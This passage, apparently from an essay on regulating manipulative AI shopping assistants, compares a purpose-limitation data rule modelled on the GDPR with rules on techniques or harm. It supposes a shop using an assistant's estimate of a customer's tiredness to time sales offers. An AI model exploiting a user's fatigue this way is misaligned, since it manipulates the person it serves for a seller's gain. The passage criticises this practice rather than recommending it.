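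The case for restricting data about individuals is better, because the shop needs information about this customer to time its suggestions for the evenings when she is tired. A law could let the assistant estimate her tiredness only for purposes she has chosen, and forbid the shop from using the estimate for sales. This would extend an existing principle, since the GDPR already limits the reuse of personal data for new purposes. But the shop could still send everyone its most expensive offers at eleven at night, and only a rule about techniques or harm would stop that.
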